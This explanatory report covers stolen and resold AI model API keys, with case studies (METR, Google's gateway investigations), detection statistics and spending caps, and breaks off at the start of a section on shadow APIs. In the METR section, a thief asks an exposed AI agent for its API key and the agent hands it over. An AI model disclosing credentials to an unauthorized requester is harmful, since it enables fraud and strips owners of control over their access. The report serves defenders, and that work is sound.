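# Detecting and tracing unauthorized use of leaked AI model access

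## What leaked model access is and where it leaves traces

Access to an AI model has leaked when someone unauthorized gets a means of running it, such as a stolen key, a login that a contractor gave to a friend, or a copy of the file that holds the model. The trade in leaked access is recent. In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig described intruders who broke into a company's cloud account and sold other criminals access to the language models there. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New 'LLMjacking' Attack Exploits Stolen Cloud Credentials*, Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking (an LLM is a large language model) and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Demand seems to have grown since. SecurityBrief, summarizing Google's research, reported that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, and in November Google Threat Intelligence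 Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) put the fraudulent cloud bills at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Victims notice the bill first, but leaked access also weakens a lab's control over who uses its models. Labs ban people who use models for crime, limit some models to vetted customers and withhold others entirely. Most of these controls apply to accounts, so someone using another person's account evades them, and a ban then falls on the wrong customer. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, warning of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" run on stolen access. Labs therefore need a way to detect leaked access, preferably soon after it leaks.

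### Keys, tokens and weights

Most people who use an advanced model never have a copy of it. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the computers of a provider, which may be the lab that trained the model or a cloud company that offers the lab's model to its own customers. A customer's program sends text to the provider over the internet, and the provider runs the model on that text and sends back an answer.

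An application programming interface (API) lets one program call another. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that tells the provider which account is calling. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* describes the key as a unique code that identifies the customer's requests, but the key does not show who is sending them. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares it to a credit card number. Anyone who obtains the key can run up charges, which are billed to the customer, evaluator or contractor to whom the provider issued the access.

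Providers count and price most use in tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. The count covers the text sent in, the text sent back and, for models that reason before answering, reasoning that the customer pays for but doesn't see. Security writers also use "token" for a kind of login credential, but here it always means the unit of text. To bill customers, a provider must therefore keep at least a count of the tokens each account used, whether or not anyone checks it for signs of theft.

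Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run the model without the provider. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall the copies once this happens, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and monitoring use becomes harder. The same is true of a stolen copy. A provider can cancel a key in seconds but has no equivalent way to disable weights on somebody else's disk.

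### Three kinds of leak, and who can see the use

Stolen credentials are the most common case in the public record. Developers publish code containing their keys, intruders find keys in cloud accounts, and malware collects them from laptops. The account holder can see the resulting use on a usage page and a bill, and the provider can see it in its request logs. These logs typically record each request's time, key, network address, model and token count. Providers vary in how much of the text of requests and responses they keep, and some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none.

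Theft of a key can show up as a sudden jump in the bill. The Hacker News (2026) relayed a complaint from a Google Cloud customer who normally paid $180 a month and reported charges of $82,314 over two days in February 2026, after someone stole a key. That is more than 450 times the usual monthly amount, an increase that is obvious without statistical analysis. But the bill reveals theft only if the account holder pays for the use, looks at the charges and normally spends little enough for the theft to stand out. None of these conditions held when thieves used a key belonging to the AI evaluator METR, whose credits, as METR (2026) explained, were free.

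Unauthorized use is harder to detect when the account holder, or someone working for them, shares legitimate access with an outsider. The login is valid, and the person best placed to complain about odd charges may be the one who caused them. OpenAI's terms forbid sharing keys, and OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* warns that the practice obscures usage tracking even among trusted colleagues. The log ties each request to a key, so two people using one key look like one heavy user. A contractor's employer might notice the sharing, but otherwise the provider's logs are the only independent record.

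Copied weights leave neither record, because the model runs on computers outside the provider's control and the provider receives no requests and issues no bill. A cloud company that rents out the hardware might see heavy computation but would have little reason to know which model was running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. I would not rely heavily on that finding, since a thief who kept quiet would leave little to document, and weights can also leak without theft if a partner who lawfully holds a copy passes it on.

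| Kind of leak | Provider's request logs | Account holder's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Show the use, mixed with the account holder's own | Shows the use, if the account holder pays and checks |
| Legitimate access shared with outsiders | Show the use under a valid login | Shows a total that the account holder may have no wish to question |
| Copied weights | Show nothing | Shows nothing |

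### From exposure to containment

Four moments matter in any leak. Exposure is when an outsider could first obtain the access. First misuse is when an unauthorized person first uses it to run the model. Detection is when the provider or account holder realizes something is wrong. Containment is when the access stops working, for example because the provider revokes the key.

The time between a key's exposure, its first misuse and its containment varies widely. In early 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a key in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that GitGuardian, a company that scans for exposed secrets, alerted the employee on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, at least 59 days after it was exposed, and gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of them unreleased. GitGuardian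 then contacted xAI's security team, and the code was gone from GitHub within hours. But anyone who had already copied the key could keep using it until xAI revoked it. KrebsOnSecurity described no actual misuse.

Under an arrangement with Anthropic, GitHub scans public code for Anthropic API keys and notifies Anthropic, which automatically deactivates them and emails the owner. This can stop misuse before it begins, but it only covers keys exposed in public GitHub code.

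Misuse can generate requests very quickly. Sugue cites a case from Google's investigations with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 every second. A monthly invoice would arrive weeks too late, and even an immediate warning doesn't contain the misuse. OpenAI tells customers that a spending alert alone does not stop traffic. A hard spending limit does, but it sometimes blocks legitimate requests, and spending can still slightly exceed it.

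Breach investigators have a standard measure for one of these intervals, dwell time, which runs from the start of an intrusion to its detection. The security firm Mandiant reports on it from investigations that totaled over 500,000 hours in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). For a stolen key, dwell time is roughly the time between first misuse and detection. For weights, the last point on the timeline may never come, because hosting sites can take down a leaked copy, which deters casual users, but someone determined can find or keep another.

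### Noticing misuse and tracing it

A provider can notice misuse without learning much about it. Tracing means working back from observed use to the leaked credential or model copy, and then to the people using it. To revoke a key, the provider only needs to identify which key was used, and the request log usually records that.

Account holders can make the source of a leak easier to find by issuing separate keys in advance. OpenAI recommends one for each team member, and Anthropic recommends separate keys for development, testing and live products. The account holder can then trace an unusual burst of requests to one person or system and switch off only that key. If the whole company shares a single key, an investigator knows that something leaked but has to check every person and system using the key to find the source.

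Identifying the people using a leaked key is much harder than identifying the key. The address in the log may belong to a reseller gateway, a service that pools access from many accounts and sells it on. Hundreds of buyers may then share one key, and a single buyer's requests may use a different key every hour. Sysdig's researchers found signs of such an intermediary in 2024.

With copied weights the order reverses, and nobody observes the misuse as it happens. Someone finds a suspicious model or text and must establish its origin before anyone can say that a leak took place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models in circulation among its research needs.

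Defenders have several methods for detecting and tracing unauthorized use. Usage anomaly detection flags activity that differs from an account's past activity or from that of similar accounts. Account linking connects accounts that share features, such as payment details or network addresses, so that investigators can treat them as one operation. A canary credential is a decoy key or login with no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders expose to record who attacks it and how. A watermark is a signal that a developer adds to a model's outputs or weights and can later test for. A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model, whether it arose in training or the developer added it.

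### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider has issued 1,000,000 keys, of which thieves hold 100. It builds a detector that catches 99% of the stolen keys and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That 1% is the false positive rate, the share of legitimate cases that a test wrongly flags. Both figures sound excellent. The numbers of alarms are:

- true alarms: 99% of 100 stolen keys = 99
- false alarms: 1% of 999,900 legitimate keys = 9,999

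The share of alarms that are real is 99 / (99 + 9,999), or about 1%, even though the detector is working correctly. Legitimate keys outnumber stolen ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on legitimate keys produces many more false alarms than real ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is the share of all keys that are stolen.

The example adapts one from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), which uses a medical test with the same proportions and then applies the reasoning to computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office network with two intrusions a day among a million log entries. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false positive rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to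 70% reduced the share of real alarms only to 58%. False alarms were the limiting factor, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a system well before 99% of its alarms were false.

Alarms also take time to investigate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a figure of 12 alerts an hour for one analyst. At that pace, one analyst would need about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour working days, to check the 10,098 alarms in the example and find the 99 stolen keys. If the detector ran daily and flagged as many keys each time, the provider would need more than a hundred analysts working only on these alarms.

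A crude way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold so that only more extreme behavior triggers an alarm. This also reduces detections, but it can still be worthwhile. It is better to use a signal that legitimate customers rarely produce. If the signal appears in 0.01% of legitimate keys and 70% of stolen ones, the provider gets about 100 false alarms and 70 true ones, so 41% of its alarms are real. The provider loses 29 detections but avoids about 9,900 false alarms.

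Combining signals can have a similar effect. Suppose the provider adds a second test as good as the original and acts only when both fire. If the tests err independently, 98 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so roughly half are real. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because a customer who launches a new product may send more requests, from new places, to a model it has never used before, all in the same week. If the second test also fired on a fifth of the customers the original wrongly flagged, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and fewer than 5% of alarms would be real.

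A provider can also focus on keys that are more likely to be stolen, such as those a scanner has already found in public code. The stolen share of these keys is presumably far above 1 in 10,000. If it were 1 in 100, about half of the original detector's alerts would be correct. Erbacher suggests removing activity known to be legitimate before running the detector and merging duplicate alerts afterwards.

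Account holders face the same odds on each key as providers do, but they have far fewer keys and can check an alarm with little effort. A provider that sees a sudden rise in requests cannot easily tell a thief from a customer with a new project. If someone at the customer's office notices the rise, they can ask their colleagues about it.

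## The key stolen from METR: misuse hidden in heavy use

A customer can ask colleagues about an unusual rise in use, but someone first has to recognize that it is unusual. In 2026, a thief used a key stolen from METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI models can do, to run models for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000.

METR tests some models before their release, so it holds keys to non-public models and to models without their usual safeguards. It keeps those keys behind internal barriers. The stolen key gave access only to publicly available models, and METR found no sign that the thief gained any further access, but it still treated the theft as a near miss.

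### How the key got out

In March 2026, according to METR, one of its researchers was running AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held a key to METR's general account. The researcher had deliberately put the app that controlled the agents on the public internet, behind a Google sign-in.

The app was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written it from loose instructions. It had a fail-open flaw, so when the sign-in check broke, the app let visitors in and gave no warning. For several days anyone could open it. METR suspects that the thief was searching newly registered websites for ones that seemed to run AI agents. The thief then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent supplied it.

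METR gives three reasons for missing what followed. Its staff were accustomed to heavy use, since a large evaluation consumes enormous numbers of tokens. They were also accustomed to error messages. Providers limit the requests or tokens they accept from an account each minute, and return a rate-limit error for anything above that. These errors can be a useful warning, because they may mean that the account is sending more than its owner thinks. But METR often saw spurious ones when it tested unreleased models, and its staff had learned to ignore them.

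METR's internal usage dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users, so a researcher who hit an error could not always use it to check whether the error was real.

The last reason was that the model's developer had given METR the credits, so spending had no natural ceiling, and METR had no way at the time to set a limit on a key of this kind. This seems the most important of the three reasons for AI labs, which have good grounds for giving outside evaluators free access. An evaluator with free credits has little incentive to watch its total spending, and the developer, which bears the cost, expects heavy use.

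METR eventually recognized that the increase did not come from any evaluation. METR does not say what prompted the check. It then quickly traced the increase to the researcher's server, revoked all the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine and told the AI company. It copied the server's disk for investigators, and an outside security firm, Calif, confirmed that the thief had taken only the one key.

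Afterwards, METR tightened its rules on putting credentials on personal machines and began reviewing apps before researchers make them public. It added spending alerts to keys where it could and set up monitoring for unusual key use. It also worked to remove "noise" alerts, because staff soon learn to ignore them.

### The campaign in May

METR learned of its second incident in early May 2026, when someone warned it that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to the most advanced models. METR then saw the hackers search its public systems for weaknesses, largely with AI agents. They tried stolen passwords, scanned new services as they came online and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

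During the same period, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished evaluation results, some from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had touched the same route in passing, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the flaw or read anything private. METR had taken the route offline early in the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

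Outsiders therefore supplied both warnings that mattered in May. A lab that issues keys to evaluators cannot count on such tips, so monitoring the keys themselves is important.

### Comparing each day with a baseline

Usage anomaly detection starts from a baseline, a description of normal use. The simplest baseline has two numbers, the average amount used per day and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day lies from that average. The detector then turns each new day into a z-score:

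z = (today's use − average use) / standard deviation

A day of average use has a z-score of 0. If daily use follows a bell curve, about one day in six scores above 1, and about one in 740 scores above 3. A common rule is to raise an alarm at 3.

The METR theft came to $600,000 over 21 days, or about $28,600 a day. METR has not published its normal spending, so this example assumes that its legitimate spending had a standard deviation of $30,000 a day. The theft would then add 28,600 / 30,000 = 0.95 to each day's z-score. On an average day during the theft, total spending would be at a level that legitimate spending alone reached about once a week.

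The rule of 3 would probably miss this theft. On each day of the theft, the chance of an alarm would be only about 2%, because METR's own spending would also have to be unusually high that day. Over the full three weeks, the chance of at least one alarm is about 35%.

### Adding up small excesses

What gives the theft away is that the excess keeps coming. One day at 0.95 means nothing, but legitimate use should produce low days as well as high ones, and three weeks that average 0.95 are very unlikely to be chance. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output, makes use of this. It keeps a running total S:

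S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + z today − k)

The test subtracts a small allowance, k, every day so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate in S. It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, h. Statisticians usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, which is about 0.48 for a shift of 0.95. A common choice for h is 5.

On a normal day z averages 0, so the total S tends to fall by 0.48 until it reaches zero, where it stops. During the theft it rises by an average of 0.95 − 0.48 = 0.47 a day. If every day were average, S would reach 4.70 on day 10 and 5.17 on day 11, when the alarm would sound. Real spending varies from day to day, which could move the alarm by several days either way, but the average wait is still 10 or 11 days. By day 11 the thief would have used about $314,000 of credits, so the test would have saved a little under half of them.

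This gain over the rule of 3 adds almost no false alarms. With these settings, either test would wrongly flag a single account about once in two years. But the wait depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. In the table, both tests keep that false-alarm rate, and the cumulative-sum test's allowance and threshold are adjusted for each row. The waits are approximate and assume that one day's spending does not affect the next.

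| Assumed standard deviation per day | z-score added by the theft | Average wait with the rule of 3 | Average wait with the cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.86 | 2 days | 2 days |
| $30,000 | 0.95 | 49 days | 11 days |
| $60,000 | 0.48 | 172 days | 31 days |

If METR's spending varied by $60,000 a day, even the cumulative-sum test would, on average, have raised an alarm only after the theft had ended. A thief who took half as much from an account whose spending varied by $30,000 a day would be equally hard to detect. The test makes a patient thief easier to catch, but it cannot quickly detect small thefts from accounts with very irregular spending.

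Assuming that days are independent also makes the test look better than it is. An AI evaluation may run for a week, and the test can't distinguish a week of heavy legitimate use from a week of theft. An evaluator could subtract the use it expects from scheduled evaluations and test only the remainder. METR's staff did something similar by hand when they noticed that the increase matched no evaluation. A provider usually doesn't have the evaluation schedule, so the account holder is much better placed to make this check.

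A baseline that updates itself can also come to include the stolen use. If it averages the last 30 days, then after ten days of theft a third of those days include stolen use, and the average has risen by about $9,500. The apparent excess has fallen from $28,600 to about $19,000, and it keeps falling. Leaving the most recent weeks out of the baseline avoids this, but the detector then adjusts more slowly to real growth and flags customers whose business is doing well.

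### Smaller units and similar accounts

Much of the difficulty in the METR example comes from testing the whole account at once. Suppose 25 researchers, each with a separate key, produce the $30,000 of daily variation, and they work independently and spend similar amounts. Independent variations partly cancel, so each key would have a standard deviation of only $6,000 (30,000 divided by the square root of 25). A theft of $28,600 a day on one key would score 4.8, and the simple rule of 3 would catch it on the first day about 96% of the time.

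Running 25 tests a day instead of one raises the false alarm rate from about one every two years to about one a month. That looks well worthwhile for an organization like METR, where someone can ask the researcher concerned. It is much harder for a provider, because a million keys under the same rule would produce about 1,350 false alarms a day.

New keys have no past use to compare with, so a detector can use peer comparison instead, calculating the z-score from the average and standard deviation of similar accounts. Peer comparison also helps when everyone's use changes together, such as after the release of a popular model. A detector that used only each account's history might then flag thousands of customers, while peer comparison would flag those whose use rose much more than the rest.

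Peer comparison depends on grouping similar customers together. Few organizations use models the way METR does, so a provider that grouped it with ordinary research nonprofits would probably flag it constantly. A thief could also run up a bill that is absurd for a small business without being noticed, if the provider compared that business with large companies.

Besides measuring spending, a detector can apply the same arithmetic to the number of errors, or flag a model the account has never called or a region it has never sent requests from. These signals may work better than spending when an account's spending is irregular, although researchers who travel or try new models will also trigger them.

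### The same sort of theft on a small account

In February 2026, a thief ran up $82,314 in two days on the account of the Mexican developers, who usually spent $180 a month. That was about $41,200 a day, only 1.4 times the daily rate at METR. The developers' normal use was about $6 a day. If that varied by $6 (again an assumption), each day of the theft would have scored nearly 6,900. At an even pace, the thief would have passed the usual monthly bill in just over six minutes.

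Any detector would have caught this, but the developers discovered it only after the surge. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that they then deleted the exposed keys and switched off access to Gemini, Google's family of models. A Google representative pointed them to the company's "shared responsibility" policy, under which Google runs the infrastructure and customers protect their own keys. As of early March, Google had not reduced the bill.

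One of the three developers called the jump "obvious abuse" in a Reddit post that Tech Newsday quoted. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reported that the developer also proposed that providers freeze services after an extreme jump until somebody reviews it. The developer seems right that the jump was statistically abnormal, but a freeze could also shut down a legitimate product just as it becomes popular. Still, a 450-fold rise is rare enough that a provider could reasonably pause the key and ask the customer to confirm, since most small firms would prefer an hour's interruption to an unexpected $80,000 bill.

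### Alerts that arrive too late

Some customers had alerts and still lost a great deal. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a developer posting as zanbezi describes a project with a budget alert set at €80 and a separate alert for unusual costs. At the average pace of the misuse, spending would have passed €80 in little more than a minute, but both alerts arrived a few hours later. By the time the developers reacted, the bill was about €28,000, and delayed charges brought the final total above €54,000. Google classified the use as valid because it came from the developers' own project, and refused to adjust the bill.

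Budget alerts based on the finished bill are delayed because providers often calculate costs well after the use. Providers can count requests and tokens as they arrive, and a rough cost estimate from those counts is good enough to trigger an alert.

Even a prompt and accurate alert is useful only if someone reads it. The blog post *rough weekend* describes a theft that began on the evening of July 4, apparently from Southeast Asia. At 11:47 p.m. an automatic email reported spending of $515.85 against an expected $0.10, but nothing stopped the charges. No one looked until the next day, when a different alert rang the blogger's phone. As at METR, credits delayed the cost to the account holder. The thief used about $850 of them before the provider began to charge the blogger's card.

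### What a spending cap can and cannot do

A spending cap takes effect without waiting for a person to act. In March 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly caps for individual projects, with a delay of about ten minutes. At the pace of the February theft, ten minutes would cost about $290. The feature came about a month too late for the Mexican developers, who would have lost several hundred dollars instead of $82,000 if they had set a cap of $250.

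In *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, Baker (2026) counted five launches of spending controls by large AI and cloud companies between June 18 and August 26. In one of them, on July 22, OpenAI restored the hard limits it had removed from its API. While those limits were unavailable, a customer reported in *Project limits not being respected* that they had exceeded a project's $1 budget and received a warning email, but could still make requests. Now, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, requests fail once spending reaches a hard limit, until the customer raises the limit or a new month begins.

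Google also added anomaly detection. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) describes a system that learns a seasonal baseline for each service's daily cost, so a busy Monday need not look anomalous after a quiet Sunday. The system uses early estimates rather than the finished bill and lists the three items that contributed most to a rise. Customers don't have to choose a threshold, which helps small firms because they are the least likely to have set one.

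Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that Google's caps use estimated costs at list price and ignore credits and discounts. METR lacked a cap of this kind, which works even when the customer's use is free. But Google lifts the cap automatically at the start of the next month, so a thief can start again unless someone has revoked the stolen key.

Alongside the project caps, Google introduced a ceiling for each billing account, which rises automatically as the customer's use increases and its payment history lengthens. This helps growing businesses, but it also lets a thief spend more on the account of a customer who has long paid on time. Johnson (2026) reported in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* that Google later refunded two customers who had complained publicly about stolen keys, but kept the automatic increases. Customers who want a fixed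 limit have to set their own.

A cap on the whole account may do very little for a heavy user. Suppose that METR's legitimate use averaged $50,000 a day, or $1.5 million in a 30-day month, and that it set a cap of $2 million to leave room for busy periods. If the theft began on the first of the month and lasted 21 days, total spending when it ended would be $1.65 million, still below the cap. METR's own use would reach the cap on day 28, a week after the theft ended, and the cap would then block its evaluations.

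A cap on a smaller unit, such as the researcher's key, would have worked far better. A thief spending at the average rate would have reached a limit of $5,000 a month in about four hours. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes how a customer can set such limits by dividing its account into workspaces, each with its own keys, monthly spending limit and rate limits. But the customer has to create them, and a limit on the default workspace may miss some kinds of use. Someone also has to decide how much each project needs, and researchers will complain when an experiment stops halfway. These drawbacks seem minor for free evaluation credits, and the lab that gives the credits could set the limit itself.

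### How often detection works

No public study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure what share of stolen model keys providers or customers detect, or at least none is easy to find. Such a study would need a large set of keys confirmed as stolen, with their usage logs, and the providers that hold this data have commercial reasons to keep it private. The waits calculated above therefore apply only to the tests under the stated assumptions, and nobody outside the providers can say how close real detectors come to these waits.

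*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) is the nearest research, though it tested detectors that look for AI agents following an attacker's planted instructions rather than for stolen keys. Given an attack and a legitimate run, one detector would score the attack higher about 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of runs, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of legitimate runs that resembled attacks moved that number from about 8 to about 25. Heavy but legitimate use like METR's would presumably cause false alerts in a detector of stolen keys too, and stolen keys are probably much rarer than 2%.

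Individual cases at least show that monitoring can work. Rosada (2026), in *By the time the invoice arrives, it's too late*, compares two thefts of Gemini access from customers of the cloud services company FOTC. The first, in May 2026, cost half a million euros in three days. FOTC then built a detector, which helped stop the second theft, from another customer two months later, within hours. FOTC is describing its own product, and two cases are too few to establish a detection rate. Still, Rosada's remark that the hardest part was deciding when an alert was warranted is consistent with the problem of false alarms.

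AI providers sometimes notice misuse of stolen keys before their customers do. In October 2026 an intruder used a key from an inactive account to enter internal test workspaces at Comet, a company that makes software for evaluating AI applications, and obtained 29 keys. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an AI provider saw unusual activity and alerted Comet. In METR's case, the customer alerted the AI company, after three weeks of unauthorized use that the company could have seen in its own logs.

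## Stolen keys resold through gateways: Google's 2026 investigations

A thief who has no use for an AI model can still profit from a stolen key, because resellers will pay for the access. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, which Google owns, described this trade based on thefts Mandiant had investigated that year. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. The main figures, quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), are fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million at some organizations before the access was cut off. Google did not give the number of incidents or victims, as *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) points out. Google chose to show these large cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

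### How a gateway sells stolen access

Google noticed that some criminals specialize in breaking in, while others run the reseller gateways that Google calls LLM Mixers. A gateway issues each subscriber a key. When the subscriber's program sends a request, the gateway replaces that key with a stolen one from its pool and forwards the request to the provider. The answer returns through the gateway. The provider bills the stolen key's owner and has no record of the subscriber.

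Jet Night, one of the gateways Google named, advertised unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. According to Duggan, a comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. If a subscriber sent 500 requests a day and each cost one cent, the operator would owe the provider $150 a month and lose $90 on that subscriber. Google believes Jet Night relies on stolen keys to make a profit.

Some of the keys come from public code, and others from badly configured cloud accounts. A group Google tracks as UNC6993 used a misconfigured key to enter a company's cloud account, gave itself access to a model service and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. The same group ran a fake sign-up page that persuaded people to paste in a live login credential (David, *LLMjacking*, 2026). The credential let the group in without a password or a second login check.

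Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, has handled cases in which thieves connected exposed credentials to a gateway for resale within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the theft. Unit 42 did not name the victims, so this loss may be one of those Google described.

The trade was much smaller in 2024. In the first LLMjacking case, Sysdig found that intruders entered through a vulnerable version of Laravel, a common tool for building websites. They took cloud credentials from the system and looked for Anthropic's Claude models. Sysdig's follow-up, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, reports on attackers' requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers. There were usually hundreds of requests a day, but in July 2024 about 61,000 arrived within three hours.

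Marketplaces then began selling stolen access. Pillar Security traced access stolen in a campaign it called Operation Bizarre Bazaar to the site silver.inc, which resold it at discounts of 40% to 60%. On average, the operators checked whether an exposed system worked two to eight hours after somebody had scanned the internet for such systems. A company that finds its own exposed system the next morning may therefore be too late.

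### One victim or two?

Besides the burst of more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, Google reported nearly $1 million in costs to a victim in connection with Jet Night. Press accounts differ on whether these figures describe the same case. Sugue reports them separately, as "one incident" and "one case". Duggan links both to Jet Night and a single victim, as does Antipov (2026) in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours").

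Both figures probably concern one victim, but it is unlikely that the whole bill came from those eight hours. Each request would then have cost almost $2. MSSP Alert reported 80,000 requests and a cost of $24,000 to $30,000 for the 2024 burst, or 30 to 38 cents per request. Long requests to an expensive model can cost $2, so the higher cost per request doesn't rule out a single burst. But Google probably wouldn't have chosen "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" as its headline figure if one victim had lost nearly ten times as much in eight hours. It seems more likely that the bill grew over several days and that the burst was only part of it.

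The burst was also far too large for one person. Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a single user might make 500 to 1,000 requests a day, so 500,000 requests would be a day's use for 500 to 1,000 people. One gateway could have that many customers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a reseller, Poison Claude, whose operators accidentally revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. But AI agents send many more requests than people typing questions, so a much smaller number of customers could have produced the burst.

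### Signals before the burst

The thieves usually take several steps before they run up a large bill, and each step leaves a record. They first check that a key works. One group collected keys from public code and tested each with a request for a single token of output. Google found that the victim's detection tools missed these tests. Each test costs a fraction of a cent, so a detector that monitors daily spending, like those applied to the METR theft, would miss it.

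An account holder could look for tiny requests directly, but legitimate programs also send them, for example to check that a service is running. The provider has an advantage because it can compare requests across accounts. If one network address sends a tiny request with each of fifty keys belonging to fifty unrelated customers, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

Thieves who enter through a cloud account often have to switch on a model service. In several of Google's incidents, the victim had never used one, and the intruders activated it and ran up the bill in minutes or hours. Business Standard (2026) describes a similar case from May 2026, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. The cloud service at first refused the intruder access to its models. The intruder then gained wider permissions, completed the cloud company's required steps for access, and sent nearly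 200,000 requests in the first two minutes. That is about 1,700 per second, nearly a hundred times the average rate in Google's burst.

Some intruders then create new identities. Sugue describes one who kept creating and deleting service accounts, which are logins for software, while watching the billing page to see how much the victim owed. Each new account had its own request quota and no past use to serve as a baseline. Testing each account separately would have helped METR, but it works badly here because no account lasts long enough, so the defender also needs to track total use across the project. Repeatedly creating and deleting accounts is also a sign of an intruder, although some companies' software does this legitimately.

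Extra accounts also make containment harder. Google found that intruders searched code, logs and databases for more credentials and created keys of their own. If the victim revokes only the first stolen key, the intruders can keep using the others.

The incident response company Blackpanda describes a logistics group in Singapore that stopped such a theft early. In June 2026, the group's infrastructure team found keys and service accounts that nobody had requested, and a rented virtual machine large enough to stand out on a billing report. The team revoked the keys and accounts and stopped the machine that morning. The group was fortunate that the machine was so noticeable, because it had hundreds of projects under one corporate account, too many to track fully.

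### Why an alert on first activation works well

Google recommends that companies treat any unauthorized activation of a model service as a critical incident. An alert for new activations should produce fewer false alarms than one for spending, because a project rarely activates a new service but its spending changes every day.

Suppose a company has 300 cloud projects, and 30 of them start using a model service for legitimate reasons during a year. An alert on every first activation would produce 30 false alarms. Testing each project's spending daily and alerting at a z-score of 3 would produce about 150, even if spending followed a bell curve. The company can avoid most of the 30 by keeping a list of approved projects and alerting only on the others. Someone can usually resolve each remaining alarm with one question to the project's owner.

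The alert also comes before the first expensive request. In the CrowdStrike case, both the refused attempt to reach the models and the change in permissions came even earlier. Google advises companies to block model services by default and allow them only where needed, which makes refused attempts more informative.

This alert is much less useful to a provider, because thousands of its customers may activate a model for the first time on an ordinary day, and the provider has no list of which customers had their employer's approval. The alert also doesn't help a victim that already uses the service, or one that loses a key to an account where the models are already on, and it would have missed the METR theft.

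The bill usually arrives too late to prevent such losses, and even fast cost estimates can come too late. If the 200,000 requests in the CrowdStrike case had cost ten cents each, the thief would have spent $20,000 in two minutes. A spending cap with a ten-minute delay would not have prevented any of it. Unit 42 warns that a thief with a privileged login can remove spending limits and turn off alerts and logging. Companies therefore need to set these controls from a login that the people running individual projects do not have.

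### Tracing a gateway from the buyer's side

An investigator who starts from a victim's log can sometimes find the seller. Unit 42 connected malicious requests to servers running new-api, an open-source program that stores keys, forwards requests and charges customers. It found a storefront with a price list on one of them. But anyone can download new-api, so its use does not identify the operator, and the victim's log contains no information about the buyers or the other victims whose keys are in the pool.

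Anyone can subscribe to a gateway, send it requests and study the answers, but a buyer cannot see where the gateway gets its access or be sure that requests reach the advertised model. A low price is weak evidence of theft, because operators also collect free credits through bulk registrations, exploit corporate discounts and split $200 subscriptions among dozens of users, according to Tom's Hardware. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants resell Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad.

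### An audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) audits what it calls shadow APIs. These are gateways that sell access to well-known models through their own keys, evade the developers' regional restrictions and do not disclose where they send requests.

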